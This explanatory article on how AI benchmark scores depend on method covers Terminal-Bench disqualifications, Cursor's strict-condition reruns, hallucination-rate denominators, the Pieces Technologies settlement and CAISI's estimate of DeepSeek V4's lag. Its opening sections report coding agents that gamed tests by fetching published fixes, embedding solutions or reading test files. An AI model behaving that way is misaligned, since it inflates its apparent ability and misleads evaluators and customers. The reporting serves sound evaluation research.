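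The harsher penalty for submitters makes sense, since they control their own software but cannot fully control what a model does with it. Terminal-Bench has removed OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock, because its software contained encrypted solutions. OpenBlock apologised publicly. It had earlier changed the time limits in another submission, and said it had not known this was forbidden. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, included the tests for each task. QuantFlow said this was an accident. Terminal-Bench still removed the entry, but invited the company to resubmit.

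ForgeCode's agent falls between the two categories. It starts each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it fetched the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The company designed the file-writing step, but the model chose what to look up. Terminal-Bench treated this as an exploit by the model and changed only those runs' scores to zero.

Terminal-Bench enforces the rules on version 2.0 by requiring a full record of every passing run and having an AI judge check them all. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings. Terminal-Bench scores cheating runs as zero, as METR's standard rule does, but wrongly failing a run affects its results much less. On a plain average, wrongly failing 5% of runs lowers the score by 5 points, whereas the same mistake on METR's longest tasks could change a time horizon severalfold.

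### Cursor's scores under open and strict conditions

The company behind the coding editor Cursor went further and closed the loopholes. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the company ran coding models on real bugs that had already been fixed, first under standard conditions and then with most of the internet blocked and each software project's later history removed. Models could still download the packages the software needed.

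Before that, an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum setting, on SWE-bench Pro. It judged that the model had looked up the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. Most of these fixes came from the public web and a smaller share from the project history. Access to the project history had also inflated IQuest-Coder's score.

The table below uses these data to compare the three counting rules with an actual rerun. Its middle two rows assume that the audited runs are the ones that produced the standard score.

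| Treatment of looked-up repairs | Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|
| Count as successes | 87.1% |
| Successful look-ups drop out | about 71% |
| Count as failures | about 32% |
| New runs under strict conditions | 73.0% |

Counting cheating as failure gives a score about 40 points below what the model can do without looking up the answer. The model could apparently solve on its own roughly three-quarters of the problems for which it had found the repair. This is strong evidence that cheating can hide real ability, at least on ordinary bug repairs. The same share may not hold for the tasks Sol cheated on, because METR's long tasks may be much harder for it.

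The discard rule gives a score close to the rerun's, but this may be a coincidence. The table drops only the successful look-ups. If the auditor also found look-ups among the failed runs, dropping those too would raise the score above 71%. The rerun is also an imperfect comparison, because blocking the web removes documentation that a programmer could properly consult. Jain therefore treats the gap between the two conditions as an approximation of the effect of leaked answers.

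Strict conditions also changed how the models ranked. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test in several programming languages. Five are enough to show the pattern.

| Model and setting | Standard conditions | Strict conditions | Change in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1st to 1st |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 3rd to 3rd |
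| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9th to 18th |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 11th to 13th |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15th to 8th |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points under standard conditions but by 6 under strict ones, so more than half of its apparent advantage disappears when the models can't access the answers. GPT models generally showed smaller gaps between standard and strict scores than the latest Claude models did, so standard conditions favour Anthropic in a comparison with OpenAI.

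Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells Composer 2.5 and promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, as less exposed to leaked answers. However, Composer had the study's largest drop, from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says that Cursor does not treat the higher figure as reliable. The size of the gaps also depends on the prompt, since models tried to exploit the test more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

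Whether a look-up should count as a failure depends on what the score is for. Professional programmers regularly search the web, and Jain accepts that some tests should let a model do the same. But a customer with a new bug has no published fix to find, so the strict score is the better guide for them. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their test environments, so models can no longer find answers there, but testers still have to decide whether to block the web.

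## What a hallucination rate is a share of: the AA-Omniscience scores

In December 2025 Google's new model Gemini 3 Flash answered about 54% of the questions correctly and 42% wrongly on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The model's "hallucination rate" was 91%, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model did not answer correctly. A post on X, which TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reproduces, asked whether anyone could use such a model "for anything serious".

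### Four ways to calculate the rate

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain by declining to give a specific answer. Abstaining for lack of knowledge is different from refusing a dangerous request, which safety tests count separately. C, W and A are the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Three common rates have W as the numerator but use different denominators.

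| Formula | Share of | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| W/(C+W+A) | all questions | how often a question gets a false answer |
| W/(C+W) | answers given | how likely an answer is to be false |
| W/(W+A) | questions not answered correctly | how often the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining |

OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for wrong answers as a share of all questions, while Artificial Analysis uses "hallucination rate" for wrong answers as a share of only the questions the model did not answer correctly. The two companies can therefore publish very different rates for the same responses.

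A fourth rate applies when the model works from a supplied text, such as a patient's record that it has to summarise. The tester checks each statement in the summary against the record and reports the share that the record does not support. Under this rule, a true statement can count as a hallucination if it is not in the record, while an error copied accurately from the record does not count. The rate also depends on whether the tester counts statements or summaries. If every summary has 20 statements and one of them is unsupported, the rate is 5% of statements but 100% of summaries.

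Artificial Analysis also runs a test of this kind on legal work. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one AI judge lists claims that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and a second judge reviews the list. The result is an average number of hallucinations per task, with serious and minor ones reported separately. The average excludes runs that produced nothing readable.

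### How AA-Omniscience marks an answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, a set of 6,000 questions that an AI agent wrote using authoritative publications. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without web search or other tools. They are told in the prompt to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

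Another AI model then marks the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model would need to check a source is an abstention. Partly correct answers go in the denominator of the hallucination rate along with wrong answers and abstentions. The denominator is therefore every question the model did not get fully right, which gives a simple way to recover the share of all questions answered wrongly:

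wrong share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly. Artificial Analysis combines right and wrong answers in an index, now called the net score:

net score = 100 × (C − W) / all questions

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, and an abstention counts as zero.

### What 88% and 91% meant

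Gemini 3 Pro had caused similar confusion a month before Flash. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it had 53% accuracy, a hallucination rate of 88% and a net score of 13. Accuracy minus net score gives the share of all questions that it answered wrongly, about 40%. Its accuracy and net score were the highest of the 40 models tested.

Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy as 54% in March 2026. The model's 91% hallucination rate is a share of the remaining 46%, so it answered about 42% of all questions wrongly. It abstained or gave a partly correct answer on only about 4%. Flash rarely admitted that it did not know, which is a weakness, but it answered more than half of the questions correctly.

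The title of TechPlugged's *Gemini 3 Flash’s 91% Hallucination Rate Makes Trustworthy Answers Impossible* encourages readers to think that 91% of all Flash's answers were false, although the article itself explains that the figure does not mean this. TechRadar made the same correction but added that the 91% referred to cases with no definitive public source. In fact, the questions have published answers, which Flash failed to recall. The Decoder defined the rate as the share of false responses among "all incorrect attempts", which, taken literally, would always be 100%.

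Even the 42% is a poor guide to everyday use. Artificial Analysis chose questions that leading models find hard, and a model with web search could look many of them up. But few users tell a model to abstain when unsure, so it might guess more often than it did on the test.

The choice of denominator also explains how Google could report large improvements while the hallucination rate stayed the same. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on FACTS Parametric, a test of recalled knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, both models had a hallucination rate of 88%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was no higher than 39%, so it answered at least 54% of the questions wrongly, compared with about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly and so made fewer mistakes, but it was just as likely to give a wrong answer when it did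 not have the right one.

### The scores in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions by removing those that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so its results can't be compared with older ones. The table uses the late-2026 scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" or given as a limit are calculated from the published scores.

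| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | below 50% | 4% | at most about 4% | 46 or less |

Carbon's published net score of 0.54 and hallucination rate of 0.11 give its accuracy, c, through the equation c − 0.11(1 − c) = 0.54, so c = 0.59. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but its net score is not among the top three, so its accuracy must be below 50%. It therefore abstains or gives a partly correct answer on about half the questions.

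Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model and a high hallucination rate. It is right more than two-thirds of the time, but someone who read its hallucination rate as a share of all answers would think it was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Out of 100 questions, it gets about 9 more right than Carbon and about 17 more wrong. Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who can easily check answers, and Carbon is better for someone who will act on them unchecked.

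The older question set shows how much the denominator can exaggerate a small change. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that the hallucination rate had risen from 63.6% for Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, while accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2%. By the formula above, wrong answers rose from 22.0% of all questions to 23.8%. The hallucination rate rose nine points even though there were fewer than two more wrong answers per 100 questions. Right answers rose by the same amount, so the net score did not change.

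### When the lower rate comes with more mistakes

Two invented models, X and Y, show how the rates can disagree about which model is better. Each gets 100 questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong | 24 | 21 |
| Abstained | 36 | 9 |
| Wrong share of all questions | 24% | 21% |
| Wrong share of answers given | 37.5% | 23% |
| Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate | 40% | 70% |
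| Net score | 16 | 49 |

Model X has a much lower hallucination rate than Model Y under Artificial Analysis's rule, but it gives more wrong answers and far fewer right ones. Model Y's rate is higher because only 30 questions remain in its denominator and it abstains on few of them.

A model's hallucination rate can rise because the model learns something. Suppose X learned the answers to 20 of the questions on which it had abstained, and nothing else changed. It would now have 60 right answers, 24 wrong answers and 16 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 40% to 60%, although it had made no new mistakes.

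Real models have come close to the same reversal. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate when the test launched, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Fable 5 also answered 22% wrongly in 2026, though its hallucination rate was 64% and its accuracy was four times Haiku's. The comparison is approximate because Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded some of its grader models between the two results.

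Artificial Analysis's rate measures how a model behaves when it does not know the answer, whereas the share of all questions answered wrongly also depends on how much the model knows. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate can suit a system with a search tool, because it recognises when to look something up. In such a system, Haiku's tendency to abstain gives it an advantage over a model that guesses.

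But the rate should not be used alone. A model that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of 0%. In August 2026 a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The rate also compares models on different questions, since each model's denominator contains only the questions it did not answer correctly. For a model that knows more, that set is smaller and probably harder.

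The net score handles this better, but it has a flaw that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that abstained every time would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in their paper. No real model came close, as the most cautious still attempted 42% of the questions. The flaw also matters less at the top of the table now that the leading models score around 50.

Artificial Analysis does not use the net score in its overall Intelligence Index. Instead, it gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that always abstained would get 5 of the 15 available points. Fable 5.1, on its rounded scores, gets 6.8 points for accuracy and 1.6 for avoiding hallucinations, or 8.4 in total. If it answered five more questions per 100 correctly and made no additional mistakes, its accuracy would rise to 73%, but its hallucination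 rate would rise to 81% and its total would fall slightly, to 8.2. A model should not lose points for knowing more, so the net score would be the better component.

### OpenAI's case against accuracy tables

OpenAI had criticised the opposite convention of reporting accuracy, which treats wrong answers and abstentions alike. Its paper *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows below are calculated from the paper's figures.

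| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong share of answers given | 54% | 76% |
| Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |
| Net score | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini is 2 points ahead on accuracy, but it also gives almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI says that o4-mini guesses, and that accuracy tables reward this because a guess sometimes scores a point, while "I don't know" always gets zero. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Developers who want to rank high on these tables therefore have a reason to train models to guess.

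OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors more than abstentions and giving partial credit for suitable expressions of uncertainty. It wants the main benchmarks to score this way, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence alongside hundreds of accuracy tables. AA-Omniscience cites this argument, and its inclusion in the Intelligence Index partly meets OpenAI's demand.

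How large the penalty should be depends on the use. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs m points and an abstention earns nothing. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering gains p − m(1 − p) on average, so it pays only when

p > m/(1 + m)

With m = 1, as in the net score, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% with m = 3 and 90% with m = 9. A quiz player might accept a 50% threshold, while a doctor checking a dose would want one above 90%.

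OpenAI's comparison hardly depends on the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, since gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher than o4-mini at any penalty above 0.04 points. The penalty does determine whether Carbon or Fable 5.1 leads, because Carbon scores higher only when the penalty is more than about 0.54 points.

One objection to OpenAI's argument is that an unhelpful model can look good. gpt-5-thinking-mini left half the questions unanswered and got more than half of the rest wrong. A model that always abstained would have a higher net score than both models. TechRadar adds that users may find it clumsy if a model often says "I'm not sure", but concludes that this is probably better than false answers.

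Penalties for guessing also suit some tasks better than others. Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), grants that an attempt that might fail can still be useful, as when a model writes a new software feature. Accuracy is a reasonable score there because a programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails. Penalties make more sense for facts such as dates and doses, where a wrong answer gives no sign that it is wrong.

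The SimpleQA figures also do not show that accuracy tables caused the guessing. The two models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, and OpenAI traces the origin of hallucinations to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text and some facts follow no pattern it could learn. Accuracy tables do reward guessing, and the figures are consistent with that explanation, but they do not measure how much of the problem is due to this incentive. There is still reason to report wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a reader who sees only the accuracy scores of 22% and 24% would pick the model that is wrong three times out of four.

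### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Texas had already dealt with a disputed hallucination rate in 2024. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' charts and drafts clinical notes. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), the company's website advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 per 100,000 for "severe" ones. These two limits are the same number, and neither shows what Pieces was dividing by.

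The number of errors the rate implies could depend heavily on its denominator. Pieces had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At a rate just under the advertised limit, about 54 of those summaries would contain a severe error if the rate was per summary. If it was per statement and each summary had 20 statements, there would be about 1,080 severe errors. The numerator is also uncertain, because someone had to decide which errors were severe enough to count.

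A rate that low is also hard to establish. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Finding no errors in 10,000 summaries would therefore be weak evidence that the rate was below the advertised limit.

Texas attorney general Ken Paxton alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. On 18 September 2024, his office announced a settlement that it called the first of its kind. In the agreement, an "assurance of voluntary compliance", Pieces made commitments about its future conduct but denied breaking the law. The company told HIPAA Journal that it believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented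 the agreement. Healthcare Dive reported that the company also stressed that the settlement was not financial.

Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* reports that Pieces agreed to clearly and conspicuously disclose in its advertising the definition of the metrics it used. A useful definition of a hallucination rate has to specify what counts as a hallucination, how severe it must be and whether the rate is per statement or per summary. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describes an alternative in which a third-party auditor substantiates the claims. An audit could show that the number was right, but a hospital would still need the definition to work out how many errors to expect.

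The agreement runs for five years, though Pieces said the attorney general could end it after one. It did not settle whether the advertised rate was correct.

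## Which tests are averaged and how: DeepSeek V4's distance from the frontier

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro, an open model, on 24 April 2026. A week later, CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about 8 months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models released so far, all of them American. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), had estimated a gap of 3 to 6 months. CAISI also calculated the gap implied by DeepSeek's benchmark figures, taken at face value, as about 2 months.

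Two other groups published relevant figures but did not say how many months V4 Pro lagged. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points on its Intelligence Index, two fewer than Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

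Some of these findings changed when others reported them. DeepSeek's figure of 3 to 6 months covers only reasoning tests, but Chris McGuire quotes it as a verdict on the whole model in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* credits CAISI with the view that the gap keeps widening, and contrasts this with Artificial Analysis's index, where the gap has stayed roughly constant. But CAISI wrote only that the US tends to lead by roughly 8 months, and The Decoder inferred the widening from CAISI's chart.

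The size of the lead matters for policy. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington who wanted a larger lead had no clear answer when asked how large it should be.

### From test results to a score

CAISI combines its tests with a method based on item response theory, which exam researchers developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. AI models take the place of the students, and benchmark tasks take the place of the questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

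p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the S-shaped function that METR also uses. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds, because p/(1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, δ cancels out, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales the abilities so that 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12. (CAISI's later reports use a factor of 10 for every 400 points, which gives about 14.) GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 60% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time.

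A 14-fold difference in odds sounds larger than the difference in percentages it produces. If V4 Pro solved 9% of the hard half of a test and 91% of the easy half, it would average 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve 58% and 99%, for an average of 79%. The odds calculated from the two averages differ by a factor of less than four, because scores on the easy tasks can't rise much.

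This is a one-parameter model because it describes each task only by its difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* explains that the ability estimate then depends only on the total score, not on which tasks the AI solved. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. But a single number cannot show that an AI is strong in one field and weak in another. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine main tests and lost on five, a mixed result that under this formula could arise only by chance.

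### The tests that separate the models

CAISI gives its five fields equal weight and divides each field's weight equally among the tests in that field. The last column below shows the resulting weights for the nine tests CAISI lists for V4 Pro. The full calculation also includes older benchmarks, so the actual weights may differ.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
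| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | 20% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 10% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 10% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 10% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 10% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 6.7% |
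| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 6.7% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 6.7% |

V4 Pro is within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test and within 7 on the science tests and SWE-bench Verified. It is 33 to 39 points behind on the first three tests, which have half the total weight. Unweighted averages of the same scores show how much the choice of tests matters.

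| What is averaged | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five fields, equal weight | 83.1% | 70.7% | 63.1% |
| Nine tests, equal weight | 86.6% | 76.9% | 72.1% |
| Only the first three tests | 76.0% | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Only the other six tests | 91.8% | 87.2% | 87.8% |

In CAISI's own figures for the last six tests, V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6, which was only about two months old. CAISI drew the same conclusion from DeepSeek's figures. On the first three tests, however, V4 Pro is far behind both American models.

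There is a good argument for relying on the first three. When every model scores above 90% on a test, as on the mathematics tests, the scores barely distinguish them, and an average made up mostly of such tests makes all good models look alike. But measuring intelligence doesn't require giving hacking and abstract puzzles a fifth of the weight each. A government worried about cyberattacks might reasonably give hacking more weight, and a school choosing a mathematics tutor would give it none.

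### From a score to months

CAISI converts a score into months by finding when American models reached the same level. It matched V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro. This match depends heavily on the choice of tests. GPT-5 is missing from the published V4 table, but in CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking it scored 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 86.9% on GPQA, 91.9% on OTIS-AIME and 91.8% on SMT. V4 Pro scored higher on all four. CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two evaluations, but other tests must be the main reason V4 Pro was rated no higher than GPT-5.

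V4 Pro matched different models depending on the tester and the tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AISI in July, found that V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. The table below shows the time between each model's release and V4 Pro's, using Epoch AI's release dates for all but the last row.

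| Earlier model | Months before V4 Pro | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.6 | similar in CAISI's overall score |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.8 | V4 Pro was better in DeepSeek's internal agent test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.0 | V4 Pro came close in the same test and was similar in AISI's short tasks |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.4 | V4 Pro was better in DeepSeek's reasoning tests |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 | similar in DeepSeek's published figures, as CAISI read them |

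DeepSeek's internal agent test therefore puts V4 Pro five to seven months behind the frontier, closer to CAISI's estimate than to the two months DeepSeek's published figures suggest.

A gap in months can also stay the same while the gap in ability grows. V4 Pro was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, so Opus had about three times its odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, launched the same month as V4 Pro, was 460 points ahead of it, which more than doubled the gap. But V4 Pro still matched GPT-5, so its lag remained 8 months. This may be why The Decoder saw a widening gap in a chart that CAISI summarised with a steady figure.

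The statistical uncertainty in CAISI's score for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, would change the estimated lag by less than a month, while a different choice of tests could change it by six months. The first estimate assumes that GPT-5 also scored about 800, which means American models took roughly six months to climb from there to Opus 4.6's 999, or about 33 points a month.

The uncertainty is larger on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6. The first American models to score higher, o3 and o4-mini, had come out seven and a half months earlier. But Epoch AI's range for V3.2 is 141.0 to 147.2, and repeating the comparison with each end of the range gives lags from about 5 months to more than 11. Another method is to divide the gap in scores by the pace of progress. V3.2 was 9.4 points behind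 the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI found that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, which gives a lag of 8 months.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows after a Chinese model launches until the next one appears. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September because American companies had launched new models, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). V4 Pro has two release dates, one for the preview and one for the final version, which SemiAnalysis dates to 13 August. CAISI's 8-month figure applies to the preview, which scored 10.6 points lower than the final version on Surge AI's index of office work.

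Percentages are a worse measure of the gap than months. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. V3.2 was 6% below the leader on Epoch AI's index, and V4 Pro was 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, yet both gaps were equivalent to about 8 months. Neither scale has a natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage without any change in the models.

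### Objections to CAISI's tests

Outsiders cannot repeat two of the tests on which V4 Pro did worst. CAISI has not released PortBench, which it owns, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it used are kept mostly private by the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI answers that developers cannot train on tasks they have never seen, which is a real advantage over public benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified.

V4 Pro scored 74% on the public test SWE-benchVerified but only 44% on PortBench, which is private. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%, so V4 Pro's drop is weak evidence that DeepSeek trained it for the public tests. The simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and therefore separates strong models from weaker ones more clearly. However, because PortBench is private, no one outside CAISI can check whether its grading is fair.

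V4 Pro's hacking score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the item response model to fill in the rest. This is a standard way to handle missing results, though Stanford AIMS Lab warns that results are rarely missing at random and that the method has to account for why they are missing. The score is V4 Pro's only cyber result in the table and makes up a fifth of its average across the five fields. But raising it from 32% to Opus 4.6's 46% would lift that average by less than 3 points, to about 66%, still almost 5 points below Opus.

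CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the tests on which V4 Pro did worst, but the set may still be unrepresentative. One of CAISI's charts is more selective than its overall score. It contrasts the benchmarks DeepSeek chose with tests on which V4 Pro lagged, and leaves out the mathematics tests on which V4 Pro did well.

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. This rules out many faults in how the model was served. But GPQA is a question-and-answer test, so the match is little evidence about the agent tasks, where results also depend on the harness and token limit. LabIndex's *DeepSeek-V4* gives DeepSeek's score on SWE-bench Verified as 80.6%, almost 7 points above CAISI's. CAISI says its scores on that test tend to be lower than other evaluators' for every model, probably because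 of its prompt, harness and token budget. A token limit might lower V4 Pro's score more than most models', since Artificial Analysis found that it was among the models that used the most tokens in its tests, but CAISI did not report how often V4 Pro reached the limit.

Both sides have an interest in the answer. DeepSeek wants its model to look competitive, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to lead. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, the commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates" (quoted in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The Decoder suspects a political agenda. But CAISI published enough detail to support a more favourable view of V4 Pro than its own headline gives, as the averages above show. This counts against any suspicion that it hid the good results.

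### The cost comparison

CAISI also compared V4 Pro's cost with that of an American model of similar ability. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved.

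CAISI's exclusions are hard to defend in one respect, because its rule removed models with expensive tokens before measuring what they cost per task. Such a model can still be cheaper per task if it uses few tokens. V4 Pro's tokens are cheap, but it used 190 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis's index, and the run cost $1,071. That was less than a quarter of the $4,811 for Claude Opus 4.7, but more than the $948 for Kimi K2.6, which scored higher.

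The cost comparison also depends on which price list is used. Agents resend the same text at every step, and companies charge a lower "cached" rate for text the model has already processed. CAISI used a cached price of $0.0145 per million tokens for V4 Pro, whereas Artificial Analysis had listed $0.145 a week earlier. GPT-5.4 mini's rate was $0.075, so cached text cost either about a fifth as much on V4 Pro or almost twice as much, depending on which V4 price is right. AISI's July estimate of $1.19 for a run of 100 million tokens fits the lower price.

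The choice of reference model has an even larger effect. In September 2025, NIST reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, its closest match on short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28. Switching to V4 Pro could save an Opus user nearly all of the cost of such tasks, but might save little for someone using a small American model.

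### Later evaluations

CAISI gave its fullest account of the method in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). A model counts as part of its country's frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from that country. CAISI draws a straight trend line through each country's frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first with built-in reasoning.

GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 16 June 2026. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and found its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, then four months old. The lag behind the frontier had apparently shrunk from eight months to six. But CAISI had also dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's worst areas, and added ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine.

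The two Chinese models' scores are a reason for caution about the two-month improvement. On the eight tests with scores for both, GLM-5.2 averaged only about 1.5 points higher than V4 Pro, and more than half of that lead came from V4 Pro's estimated hacking score. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with an American model released four months after the one it matched with V4 Pro. The new mix of tests probably explains some of the difference. CAISI could have isolated this effect by also publishing V4 Pro's lag under the new mix.

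AISI found that the gap was narrowing on a set of 70 cyber tasks, which it had kept fixed to allow comparisons over time. Open models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, while V4 Pro trailed by 5 months and GLM-5.2 by 4. The gap was larger on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it was released. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

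Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it on the cyber scale using only ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. An item response model makes this possible because the difficulty of the tasks is already known from other models' results. But the method assumes that skill at building exploits is typical of a model's cyber skill in general. The wider confidence interval the institutes gave Kimi K3 allows only for the small number of tasks. They put Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the best American models, but didn't give a figure in months.

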